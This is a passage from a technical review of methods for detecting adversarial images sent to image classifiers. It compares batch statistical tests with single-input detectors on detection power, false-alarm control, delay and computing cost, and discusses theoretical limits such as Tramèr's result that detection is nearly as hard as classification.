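At 80% clean, USAD has less than half the power of VD alone. PCD contributes almost nothing, since its 6.6% is close to the false-alarm rate, but its random variation still enters the combined statistic and raises the threshold that VD has to exceed. This is a known problem with combined tests. *DUAL* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025), from which USAD takes its weighting, describes a trade-off between choosing kernels that differ from one another and choosing kernels that are each powerful. The DUAL test uses a training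 phase to select the strong ones. USAD has no such step and always includes both statistics.

Extra noise probably doesn't explain the whole loss. If the two statistics behaved like independent normal scores and one was pure noise, adding their squares would lower a power of 77.8% to about 68%, not 35%. The two tests also used different kernel bandwidths, $4\sqrt2$ for VD alone and $13\sqrt2$ inside USAD. Varying the bandwidth sixteenfold hardly changed the power on fully adversarial windows, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this on mixed ones, so the cause remains unclear.

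Adding a third statistic can also reduce the test's power. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that USAD isn't designed to detect changes that don't affect the spread or the noise response, such as a pure shift in average features, and they suggest adding MMD to detect these. When they added it, power against PGD fell from 76.9% to 61.1% at 1/255 and from 77.5% to 69.7% at 2/255.

#### Five images in fifty

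Detection is harder for the hypothetical labelling service when the attacker puts five altered images in every window of 50. At this 10% share and a budget of 8/255, USAD had 65.0% power, so it would flag about 130 of the 200 windows. SAMMD had 4.4% power, no better than its false-alarm rate.

| Adversarial share | USAD, 50 queries | USAD, 200 queries | USAD, 1,000 queries | MMD-DUAL, 1,000 queries |
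|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 57.8% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% | 3.3% |

The reference set had only 100 images, which limits how much larger windows help. For $n$ reference images and $m$ queries, power depends on the effective sample size $nm/(n+m)$. With 100 reference images, increasing the window from 50 to 1,000 queries raises this only from 33 to 91, and no window can raise it above 100. As with MMD, halving the adversarial share requires about four times the effective sample size for the same power. The service's 1,000 reference images would give an effective sample size of 500 with a window of 1,000. A larger reference set might therefore improve detection in some of the lower rows, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test one.

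### Attacks that target the statistics

Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive PGD attack on each test, with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Test | Ordinary PGD, 10 queries | Adaptive PGD, 10 queries | Adaptive PGD, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VD alone | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD alone | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The attacker can apparently restore the features' normal spread fairly easily, but has more trouble restoring their normal response to noise. This is the best argument for including PCD, which adds little against ordinary PGD on this network. But the rows use different adversarial examples, because each attack targeted only the statistic in its row. The 81.8% shows that this attack had trouble lowering both statistics together.

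The adaptive attack was also weak. Zhou and colleagues set all iterative attacks to five steps and give no separate number for the adaptive one. They gave the statistic a fixed weight of one relative to the classifier's loss, although VD, PCD and the combined statistic have different scales. They also don't report how often the attack still fooled the classifier. An attacker with more steps and a tuned weight would probably do better.

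A second experiment supports that suspicion. Each detector faced an adaptive C&W attack aimed at it, with 200 steps per image. Perturbation Forgery, the single-input detector that Wang and colleagues trained on artificial attack noise, caught none of the adversarial examples. PCD flagged 41.5% of windows of 50, and USAD flagged 44.8%.

The percentages count different things, because one detector judges single images and the other two judge windows of 50. Still, zero is striking for a detector whose AUC had stayed above 90% under its designers' own joint attacks. USAD's result is also poor, given that its power with 50 queries was 100% against adaptive PGD. The longer attack is one possible reason for the drop. Another is that C&W minimises the alteration, and the average Euclidean size here was 0.072, less than half the smallest Euclidean budget in Zhou and colleagues' other tests.

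### False alarms and harmless changes

On clean CIFAR-10 windows, the false-alarm rates of VD, PCD and USAD stayed close to 5%, as the permutation test is supposed to ensure. For USAD, this guarantee holds only if the defender estimates $\hat\Sigma$ from clean images that are not used in the test, so the service would have to keep a second pool of clean images.

The guarantee also assumes that clean traffic follows the same distribution as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't by taking the reference images from CIFAR-10 and the queries from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. PCD flagged 7.77% of these harmless windows and VD flagged 9.75%. At VD's rate, the service would have about 18 false alarms among its 180 clean windows instead of nine.

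Both statistics still separated harmless windows from attacked ones almost perfectly. With thresholds set to flag only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 windows, PCD detected 99.57% of fully adversarial PGD windows at 4/255, and VD detected 99.93%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a future version should test whether the difference exceeds a tolerable amount, rather than whether any difference exists, but they haven't yet developed a formal test for this.

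The result is encouraging but covers an easy case. CIFAR-10.1 is meant to look like CIFAR-10, while a new camera or a week of snow could change the features much more. A fully adversarial window is also the easiest to distinguish from a harmless one, and the higher threshold would reduce power on diluted windows. The experiment tested VD and PCD separately, and there are no figures for the combined statistic. The operator would also need examples of future harmless changes to set a tolerant threshold.

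### Running time and access to the classifier

With 50 queries and 50 reference images, Zhou and colleagues report these times per test:

| Dataset | VD | SAMMD | PCD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.016 s | 0.024 s | 0.117 s | 0.132 s |
| ImageNet | 0.015 s | 0.097 s | 0.759 s | 0.772 s |

The PCD and USAD timing figures probably leave out some of the computation. Making 200 noisy copies of each of 100 images requires 20,000 passes through the classifier, which a single graphics card could hardly finish in 0.76 seconds for ImageNet photographs. In a separate end-to-end measurement, PCD took 0.643 seconds on 110 CIFAR-10 images.

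Halving the number of noisy copies to 100 cut that time to 0.374 seconds and left the power at 50%, but with 50 copies the power fell to 34.8%. The defender can also compute the covariance matrices of the reference images once and reuse them. Zhou and colleagues recommend VD alone when speed matters most, but the adaptive attack is a good reason not to rely on VD alone.

Both statistics require access to the classifier's semantic features. A company that runs its own model has that access, but a customer who sees only labels or confidence scores can't use USAD in its present form.

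### Which images caused the alarm?

Zhou and colleagues show that both statistics are sums with one term per query, so an operator can rank the images in a flagged window by their contributions. For VD with a Gaussian kernel, let $\bar k_j$ be the average similarity of query $j$ to the other queries. Its contribution is

$$\frac1m\big(\hat V(Y)-\hat V(X)\big)\big((1-\bar k_j)-\hat V(X)\big).$$

Suppose the spread is 0.50 in the reference set and 0.56 in a window of 50 images. An image whose average similarity to the others is 0.10 contributes $0.06\times0.40/50$, almost seven times the average contribution of $0.06\times0.06/50$. An image with an average similarity of 0.50 contributes nothing. The ranking therefore puts the images least similar to the others first when the window is more spread out than the reference set, and reverses that order when the window is less spread out.

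For PCD, an image contributes more if its noise response is unlike those of the reference images and like those of the other queries. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining the two contributions with the weights in $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$, but they don't give a formula for the result.

Zhou and colleagues also don't test the ranking, and they state that their guarantees apply only to whole batches. An unusual but clean photograph could easily rank above an adversarial example, since VD ranks images higher when they differ from their neighbours. A false alarm also produces a ranking, with a clean image at the top, and the method doesn't specify how many images to remove. Their other suggestion is to run a single-input detector on the flagged windows, which would classify each image separately but reintroduce that detector's errors.

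## Batch or single input: detection rate, false alarms, delay and computing cost

An operator can use both kinds of detector by running a single-input detector on the windows that USAD flags. Whether this helps depends on what each kind does well alone. A batch test can combine evidence too weak to identify any single image, but it has to wait for a batch and gives every image in it the same result.

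The table compares eight detectors. The detection figures are for attackers who ignored the detector, and the last column leaves out the one classifier pass that each input needs anyway.

| Detector | Detection | False-alarm control | Wait for other inputs | Extra network passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 83% of windows of 50 | Resampling, per window | Yes | None |
| DDAD | Power not reported | Fixed threshold, per batch | Yes, about 100 inputs | None, or two if flagged |
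| USAD | 100% of windows of 50 | Permutation test, per window | Yes | 200 |
| Log-odds test | 99% of images | Thresholds from held-out images | No | 256 per noise setting |
| MDD | 97% of recordings | Threshold from clean recordings | No | A full diffusion run |
| EPS-AD | AUC of at least 99.9% on CIFAR-10 | None given | No | 20 or 50, through a diffusion model |
| Perturbation Forgery | 98% of CIFAR-10 images | Threshold on the network's output | No | One, through a small network |
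| Mimetic detector | Statistic doubled under PGD, one photograph | Threshold from clean images | No | None |

The detection column can't rank the detectors, because its entries measure different things.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a detector gives each image a score, that clean scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that an attack raises the average by half a standard deviation. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold for one score is 1.645 above the clean average. The mean of $m$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt m$, so if every image in the window is adversarial, the power of a test on the mean is

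$$\Phi\big(0.5\sqrt m-1.645\big).$$

This gives a power of about 0.13 with one input, 0.47 with 10 and 0.97 with 50, so a score that rarely detects a single adversarial image detects nearly every window of 50 adversarial images.

The calculation assumes that the defender knows the clean average exactly. With a reference set of 50 images, the effective sample size is 25 and the power falls to 0.80. With the invented labelling service's 1,000 reference images, the power is 0.96. Dependence between images lowers the power more. If all scores in a window have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, as they might in a burst of pictures from one phone, the correct threshold is higher and the power with 50 images is only about 0.42.

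Some single-input detectors also average, but over noisy copies of one image. Zhang and colleagues introduced the expected perturbation score because they found that a single score from one image contained too little information. However, noisy copies can't fully replace other images, because averaging over them evens out the noise that the detector adds but not the natural differences between photographs.

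For example, suppose that half the variance of the score comes from the added noise and half from differences between photographs. Averaging over an unlimited number of copies would remove the variance from the noise, so the shift would grow from 0.50 to 0.71 standard deviations and the power from 0.13 to 0.17. EPS-AD does far better in its experiments because its features separate most single images well, which averaging could not achieve with a weak feature.

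### When clean images dilute the window

If only 20% of the 50 images are adversarial, the average score shifts by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the power falls from 0.97 to about 0.17. The test would need 1,250 images, 20% of them adversarial, to reach a power of 0.97 again, because a shift one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many images.

MMD weakens in the same way because it is proportional to the adversarial share. At a 20% share, the MMD is a fifth of its full value, and the squared MMD, which the tests estimate, is a twenty-fifth of its full value.

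Zhou and colleagues say a key advantage of batch tests is that a larger batch can make up for the detection power lost to an adaptive attack. This holds if the share of adversarial images stays the same as the batch grows. If the attacker sends a fixed number of images, enlarging the window only adds clean ones. With ten adversarial images in a row and the same half-deviation shift, the power is 0.47 for a window containing only those ten, 0.17 for a window of 50 and 0.13 for a window of 100. The largest window does no better than a test of one adversarial image. No single window size is therefore best for an operator who doesn't know how long attacks last.

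### Why batch power and AUC don't compare

The weak score in these examples has a per-image AUC of about 64%, which is the probability $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt2)$ that an adversarial image outscores a clean one. When the same score is averaged over windows of 50 images, the test has a power of 97% against fully adversarial windows and an AUC of 99.4% for telling them from clean ones. Comparing that 97% with another detector's per-image AUC of 90% would wrongly suggest that the batch test uses the better score, when its per-image AUC is only 64%.

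AUC also summarizes performance across every threshold, while power is measured at a single false-alarm rate, window size and adversarial share. Converting one into the other requires knowing the shape of the score distributions, which papers rarely report.

A fairer comparison gives both detectors the same windows and the same false-alarm rate per window. A single-input detector can be applied to a window by flagging the window if any image in it scores high enough. At a 5% false-alarm rate per image, that rule would flag about 92% of clean 50-image windows, since $1-0.95^{50}\approx0.92$. The rate per image has to be about 0.1% to keep the rate per window at 5%.

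| Attack on a window of 50 | Power of the average score | Power of the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 images shifted by 0.5 standard deviations | 97% | 21% |
| One image shifted by 3 standard deviations | 11% | 49% |

Averaging over a batch works much better than testing single inputs when an attack leaves a faint trace on every image, and much worse when it leaves a strong trace on only one. Comparing the two kinds of detector only on fully adversarial windows, as most of the batch-test experiments do, therefore favours averaging.

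### False alarms for one image

Zhou and colleagues left single-input detectors out of their main experiments, partly because those detectors don't explicitly control the false-alarm rate. This is true of many published detectors, but a detector can judge one input at a time and still control that rate. The permutation test that could calibrate EPS-AD would also work with other single-input scores, because with one query it is a rank test.

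Suppose the defender has 99 clean reference images and one query. A shuffle of the 100 images can only change which of them plays the part of the query, so there are just 100 possible splits. With a fixed score $s$ for each image, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\,i:\ s(x_i)\ge s(y)\,\}}{100},$$

where $\#$ counts the reference images that score at least as high as the query. If the query is clean and interchangeable with the references, every rank is equally likely, so $p\le0.05$ happens at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible value is 1/100, when the query outscores all the references. Running more shuffles can't lower it, because they only repeat the same 100 splits. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 references.

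The score can be a log-odds statistic, a gradient energy or a distance from clean features, as long as the defender chooses it without using those reference images. MDD already sets its threshold in nearly this way. Of 1,000 clean recordings, 50 may score above the threshold, so a new clean recording has a 51-in-1,001 chance of a false alarm, or 5.1%. Raising the threshold so that only 49 may score above it would bring the chance just below 5%.

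The guarantee on the false alarm rate is an average over possible reference sets, but a service uses the same set all day. With 99 references and a nominal rate of 5%, the actual rate for one particular set has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 references, this falls to 0.7 points. Batch tests that reuse a reference set have a similar problem. If the set is unusual, many clean windows will look unusual compared with it.

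Batch tests have a minimum p-value as well. Zhou and colleagues count the real grouping along with the $R$ shuffled ones, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$. At the 5% level, a test with fewer than 19 shuffles cannot flag any batch.

### When most alarms are false

Even when the false-alarm rate is controlled, most alarms can be false if adversarial images are rare. Suppose 1% of the service's 10,000 daily images are adversarial, and a single-input detector catches 90% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 of the 100 adversarial images and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 90 of the 585 flagged images, about 15%, are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues use a similar example to explain why very rare attacks are hard for every kind of detector: if 0.1% of 1,000 queries are adversarial, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms, but there is only one adversarial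 example to detect.

The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more adversarial images. If the scores of clean and adversarial images are normally distributed with equal spread, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% reduces detection from 90% to about 44%. The detector then flags 44 adversarial images and 10 clean ones, so about 81% of its alarms are correct, but it misses more than half of the adversarial images.

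The same calculation applies to batch tests, with windows in place of images. If the 100 adversarial images fill two of the day's 200 windows, a test with 97% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise, on average, 1.9 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones. About 16% of its alarms would be correct, hardly more than for the single-input detector. If the attacker spreads the images across many windows, the test also loses most of its correct alarms. When 1% of the images were adversarial, USAD flagged only 6.7% of windows of 1,000 images.

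### Delay

A queue of 100 inputs fills in about 10 seconds when ten requests arrive each second, and in about 100 minutes when one arrives each minute. The first input waits the whole time and the last hardly at all, so the average wait is about half the fill time. If traffic is even, the service's 10,000 daily images arrive one every 8.6 seconds, so a window of 50 fills in about 7 minutes and a batch of 100 in about 14.

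Zhang and colleagues, who built DDAD, accept this wait for busy services, but a service with a high average request rate can still have long delays at quiet times. A service that is busy at noon may receive one image a minute at night, and the user who sends the first image in a batch then waits longest.

Sorting inputs by assigned class, as Grosse and colleagues did, lengthens the wait further. With ten equally common classes, each class's batch takes ten times as long to fill.

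Zhou and colleagues mention a sliding window as an alternative to waiting for a new batch. The service tests each arriving image together with the 49 before it. When an attack begins, almost all the images in the window are still clean, so with the half-deviation shift, about 35 adversarial images have to arrive before the power reaches 80%. By then the service may have answered most of them. Testing after every image also means 10,000 tests a day instead of 200. On a clean day, a 5% false alarm rate would give about 500 alarms, many in clusters because neighbouring windows share 49 images.

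The service can also answer every image immediately and use the batch test only to monitor traffic, so clean users experience no delay. The operator can throttle a suspicious source or investigate it afterwards, but can't take back the answers to the images in the flagged window. This approach therefore works better against an attacker who needs thousands of queries than against one who needs a single wrong label.

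### Who shares a window

When someone's attack triggers a batch test's alarm, other users who sent clean images in the same window may get no answer, wait for an inspection or, with DDAD, get a less reliable label. A single-input detector with fixed thresholds avoids this problem because its verdict on a user's image doesn't depend on what other people send.

If the service discards flagged windows, an attacker who can reliably trigger alarms can deny service to the other users in the window, regardless of how the model labels the adversarial images. With DDAD, the same attacker could force clean images through the denoiser and make the service less accurate for everyone. An easily detected attack would work best, since its purpose is to set off the alarm.

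Grouping images by account protects other users and prevents dilution. An attacker who sends 1,000 adversarial images from one account fills 20 windows of 50, and windows that are entirely adversarial are the easiest for the test to detect. But if the attacker splits the images evenly among 100 accounts, each sends only ten and none fills a window. The service could test groups of ten instead, with a power of 0.47 in the example. Ordinary users who send one or two images a day would take five to ten days to fill even a group of ten, so the service would need another way to handle them.

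### Where the computing time goes

Batch tests do four kinds of work, though not every test does all of them: they run images through a network, do the same with noisy copies, compare pairs of images with a kernel, and shuffle the groups. For a window of 50 and the service's 1,000 reference images, the numbers are:

- The reference images form 499,500 pairs, which the service can compare once and store.
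- Each new window adds 50,000 comparisons between queries and references and 1,225 among the queries, or about 1,025 per image.
- One hundred shuffles take roughly 110 million additions but no new comparisons.
- With 200 noisy copies per image, PCD needs 10,000 classifier passes per window, after 200,000 passes to prepare the reference images.

VD's formula doesn't use similarities between the two groups, but its permutation test still needs them, because shuffling puts reference images and queries in the same group.

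For large networks and small windows, extracting features for VD takes far more computation than the kernel comparisons, although Zhou and colleagues describe extraction as typically negligible next to them. A ResNet-50 needs roughly four billion multiplications for one photograph, while comparing two of its feature vectors takes about 2,000. All 51,225 new comparisons together take less than a thirtieth of the computation of one pass. VD and SAMMD add little computation because the service already needs one pass per image to produce a label, and the same pass produces the features.

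The computation that single-input detectors need varies just as much. EPS-AD makes 50 passes per ImageNet photograph, fewer than PCD's 200, but each goes through a diffusion model, which is usually far larger than the classifier. The mimetic detector needs no network. Judging a batch therefore doesn't inherently take much or little computation. The amount depends mostly on how often the detector perturbs each input and what it runs the copies through.

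A method can also need little computing per input and still take a long time to return a result. On two graphics cards, DDAD processed ImageNet photographs at a rate of about 100 in 0.4 seconds. At the service's pace, however, a batch of 100 takes 14 minutes to fill, so the first photograph waits that long before processing starts. EPS-AD uses about 2.4 seconds of one card's time on a single photograph and can return the result as soon as it finishes.

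DDAD's queue would fill in 2.4 seconds only if about 42 photographs arrived each second. At that rate, EPS-AD would need around 100 cards to keep up. Batch tests therefore suit heavy traffic, where the queue fills quickly and computing time per image matters. Slow single-input detectors are better suited to light traffic.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a large service needs to apply USAD only to small windows of its stream. Testing one window in ten at random would cut the computation by 90%. With 97% power, the service would have an 87% chance of detecting an attack at least once if it filled 20 windows, but less than a 10% chance if it filled only one.

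### A batch alarm followed by a single-input search

Zhou and colleagues regard the two kinds of detector as complementary, but they don't test using a single-input detector to search the flagged windows. The earlier figures can show when this should help.

Suppose again that 100 of the day's 10,000 images are adversarial. The batch test averages a fast score with the half-deviation shift and has a 5% false-alarm rate per window. The second detector uses a better but slower score that catches 90% of adversarial images at a 5% false-alarm rate per image. The two detectors' errors are independent.

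| | Slow detector alone | Two stages, attack fills two windows | Two stages, one adversarial image in each of 100 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images the slow detector examines | 10,000 | 592 | 539 |
| Adversarial images flagged | 90 | 87 | 5 |
| Clean images flagged | 495 | 25 | 27 |
| Share of flagged images that are adversarial | 15% | 78% | 16% |

When the attack fills whole windows, the batch test removes most of the clean traffic and hardly any adversarial images. With EPS-AD as the slow detector, examining 592 ImageNet photographs would take about 23 minutes on one card, while all 10,000 would take more than six and a half hours. But when the attack is spread thinly, the batch test lets nearly everything through, and the flagged images are no more likely to be adversarial than those flagged by the slow detector alone.

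The operator can loosen the batch test's threshold because a second, slower detector will examine the flagged windows. For a window that is 10% adversarial, raising the batch test's false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases its power from 0.10 to 0.31. The slower detector then has about four times as many clean images to check.

The independence assumption is optimistic, because a clean window that triggers the batch test probably contains unusual photographs, which the second detector may also flag, especially if both use the same features. The rank test's 5% rate no longer applies within flagged windows, because those images were selected by the batch test and the reference images weren't. Over all clean traffic, the share of images that both stages flag still can't exceed the second detector's 5%. To control the rate within flagged windows, the defender would have to collect clean windows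 that triggered false alarms and calibrate the second detector on those.

Requiring both detectors to agree also makes evasion easier, because an attacker has to get past only one of them. The attacker can evade the combined system by diluting the windows to avoid the batch test, however good the second detector is. An operator with enough computing capacity could instead run a fast single-input detector on every image and use the batch test as a separate alarm. An attacker would then have to evade both, but the service would also have to handle false alarms from both.

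## What the theory guarantees and how a metric can be chosen

An operator can control how often a batch test or a single-input detector raises a false alarm, but proofs give much less assurance about how often either catches an attack.

### What a batch test guarantees

The permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% if clean queries and reference images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the pooled images is equally likely. This holds for any sample size and any statistic, provided the designer chose the statistic without looking at which images were queries and which were references. It would hold even if the statistic were the brightness of one pixel in the first query, so the guarantee doesn't help a designer choose what to measure.

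Detection is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples. In the power formula of Liu and colleagues, the term containing the squared MMD grows with $\sqrt n$ while the threshold term shrinks, so power tends to 1 whenever the MMD is above zero. This requires both groups to grow and the adversarial share to stay the same. The statistic must also be sensitive to the difference between the groups. USAD's two statistics measure spread and noise response, so its power need not tend to 1 against an attack that changes neither.

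No test can promise high power against every attack at a fixed window size. Suppose each of $m$ queries is adversarial with probability $a$, independently of the others. With probability $(1-a)^m$ the window contains no adversarial images, and the test treats it like any clean window. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has

$$\text{power}\;\le\;0.05+1-(1-a)^m .$$

With $a=0.001$ and 50 queries, the limit is about 10% for any statistic.

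Nor does either guarantee say that an attacker caused a rejection, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the proofs for single-input detectors cover

A rank test gives a single-input detector the same kind of false-alarm guarantee. But the detector has no matching guarantee that its power tends to 1, because it tests only one input, however many noisy copies it makes.

The existing detectability proofs are narrow. Roth and colleagues' propositions leave out the effect of noise, and the theorem for the expected perturbation score assumes that pixels are normally distributed and uncorrelated.

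In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) improve the Mahalanobis detector with more robust estimates of the clean data's covariance. They prove that their algorithms converge and that the estimates have a high breakdown point, which is the share of bad data an estimate can tolerate before it becomes arbitrarily wrong. A high breakdown point helps if somebody has slipped altered images into the reference data, but neither result proves that adversarial examples lie far from clean ones. The evidence for detecting adversarial examples with perturbation metrics and feature distances is therefore mostly experimental.

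### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time doesn't matter, detection can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as classification can, even though the defender only has to notice that something is wrong.

His detector takes one input and either labels it or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the classifier

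1. runs the detector on $\hat x$ and outputs the label if there is one;
2. otherwise searches the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label.

For example, suppose a detector is robust at 8/255 and an attacker has altered an image by 4/255. The clean image is within 4/255 of the altered one and the detector accepts it, so the search is sure to find something. It may find a different image $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

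$$d(x,x')\;\le\;d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon .$$

The detector rejects or correctly labels everything within $\epsilon$ of $x$. It accepted $x'$, so the label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

The search is far too slow to use, because it must solve a hard optimisation problem for each rejected image. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but fails on new ones. He concedes that nobody has proved slow classifiers can't do better. Unless they can, a claim of robust detection at 8/255 deserves as much scepticism as a claim of equally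 accurate robust classification at 4/255.

Conversely, a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects any image within $\epsilon/2$ of one it labels differently. This detector also rejects many clean images, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

The theorem also transfers some limits on classifiers to detectors. If no classifier can combine a certain clean accuracy with a certain robustness at distance $\epsilon$, however long it computes, then no detector can do so at $2\epsilon$. (The paper prints this distance as $\epsilon/2$, but the theorem supports only $2\epsilon$.)

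#### Checking published results

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he bounded its claim from below by

$$1-\text{false-alarm rate}-\text{miss rate}-\text{the classifier's ordinary error rate},$$

and compared the result with the best known classifier at half the budget. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. The LID detector's results on MNIST implied at least 99% accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 2.1, where the best classifier reached 72%. The Mahalanobis detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 81% at 10/255, compared with 59%.

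He attributes most of the excess to weak testing, since the vast majority of the papers tried only attacks that ignored the detector. The check treats the papers' results as estimates of the worst case, so it challenges only the claim that a detector is robust. It doesn't contradict a paper that claims only that its detector catches the attacks it was tested on.

The log-odds test was one of the two detectors that passed the check, with an implied 66% at 4/255 compared with 79% for the best classifier. A later attack exposed its flaws, so passing the check is not evidence of robustness. The 66% presumably comes from Roth and colleagues' adaptive attack. Their figures for ordinary PGD on the wide network give $1-0.002-0.009-0.038$, or about 95%, and with that value the log-odds test would have failed the check.

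Perturbation Forgery fails the same check. On CIFAR-10 it missed at most 2.4% of adversarial examples at a 1% false-alarm rate. With a classifier that is 95% accurate, this implies about 92% robust accuracy. If the budget was 4/255, as in most of Wang and colleagues' tests, that figure should be compared with the 85% that Tramèr lists for the best classifier at 2/255. The best accuracy may have risen since, but the adaptive C&W attack confirmed the suspicion by getting every example past the detector.

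Defences with certified robustness fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

#### Why the argument changes for a window

The proof requires each accepted image to have the correct label. A batch test can't guarantee this, because it often accepts a window of 50 images that contains a few adversarial ones. A search for an accepted window near a rejected one might therefore find a window in which five of the 50 images are still mislabelled.

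A weaker version of the argument works for windows. Suppose a batch test accepts a clean window and rejects every version altered by up to $\epsilon$ per image in which the classifier mislabels more than 10% of the images. If an attacker alters the window by up to $\epsilon/2$ per image, a search within $\epsilon/2$ per image of the altered window will find an accepted window, and at most 10% of its labels will be wrong. Such a test would thus yield a slow but robust classifier for whole windows.

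Published power figures are weaker than this, because they are averages over random windows under particular attacks, and they fall when most of the window is clean. Classifiers that label 50 images together also have no established record, so a designer has nothing to compare the implied accuracy with.

### When clean data are enough to learn from

Many detectors learn only from clean data but must recognise kinds of input that were not in it. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues study when this is possible for out-of-distribution data, which come from classes absent from training. The detector is trained on labelled examples of the known classes, and must then classify new inputs from those classes and flag everything else, one input at a time.

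They call the problem learnable if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the best detector available as the training set grows. One rate of improvement has to cover every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration. Write $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ for the error rate of detector $h$ on known classes, $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ for the share of unknown inputs that it misses, and $\pi$ for the share of unknown inputs in the traffic. A necessary condition for learnability, whenever $\pi$ could take any value below 1, is

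$$\inf_h\big[(1-\pi)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi R_{\text{out}}(h)\big]=(1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

In words, a detector must be able to get both error rates as low as it could get either one alone.

This condition fails when the known and unknown data overlap. Suppose one type of image makes up 20% of the known data and 30% of the unknown data, and the detector separates all other images perfectly. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are unknown, flagging this type gives an error rate of $0.2(1-\pi)$, and accepting it gives $0.3\pi$. Flagging is therefore better when $\pi$ is above 0.4, and accepting is better when it is below. Clean training data contain no information about $\pi$ or the unknown images, so training on them cannot determine whether to flag or accept this type.

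Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail even without overlap if the family of detectors has limited flexibility, can flag any given input, and includes detectors that accept infinitely many inputs. For detectors based on fully connected networks, learning succeeds on non-overlapping data exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible CIFAR-10 images, a number with about 7,400 digits, so the result has little practical value.

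They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector. The most favourable case is data whose labels and styles differ clearly from those of the training images. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend the theory to common performance measures and again find both possible and impossible cases. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) no longer require a single rate that covers every case, and several of the negative results become positive.

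#### DDAD's appeal to the theorem

In the DDAD paper, Zhang and colleagues cite this work as a reason to test batches. They state that perfect detection of single inputs requires a gap between the regions the two kinds of data occupy, and that adversarial data leave no such gap. They state without proof that this theory "also applies to adversarial problems".

A proof would have to address several differences between out-of-distribution detection and adversarial detection. Out-of-distribution images belong to unknown classes, while an adversarial image of a cat still belongs to the cat class. An attacker's choices also depend on the classifier and stay within a budget, so the proof would have to define the set of possible adversarial distributions and show that it meets the theorem's conditions. Many single-input detectors are also trained on adversarial examples, which Fang and colleagues'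 setting doesn't allow.

The claim that there is no gap is also hard to reconcile with DDAD's own theorem, whose sharper form implies that clean data and the examples from a highly successful attack barely overlap. Adversarial examples are close to clean images but do not necessarily fall within the clean data.

The practical argument for batches, that weak evidence adds up over many inputs, doesn't need the theorem.

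### Criteria for a metric

The choice of metric is open for both kinds of detector, since a batch test also requires a statistic, a kernel, features and a threshold. A designer can compare candidates of either kind by checking how each behaves in the following respects:

- Unseen attacks: test the metric on families of attack that played no part in building it. EPS-AD detected PGD almost perfectly but found Diff-PGD examples less suspicious than clean photographs.
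- Benign shift: set the threshold on clean data from one source and count the alarms on clean data from another. On the newer CIFAR-10.1 photographs, PCD raised fewer extra alarms than VD.
- Adaptive attack: vary how much weight the attacker gives to evasion, and at each weight report the share of images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector.
- Cost: count the network passes per input and the wait for other inputs.
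- Dependence on one classifier: find out what somebody must redo when the operator replaces the model.

| Metric | Adversarial examples used to build it | What it needs from the protected classifier | Known weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | Yes, to tune the kernel | Features | Small or diluted windows |
| VD | No | Features | Attacks that restore the normal spread |
| PCD | No | Features of 200 noisy copies | Diluted windows |
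| Log-odds test | Yes, to set thresholds | Class scores | Adaptive attacks |
| EPS-AD | Yes, to train the kernel | Nothing | Diffusion-based attacks |
| Perturbation Forgery | Yes, for the noise statistics | Nothing | Adaptive C&W, unfamiliar kinds of photograph |
| Mimetic detector | No | Nothing | Smooth alterations |

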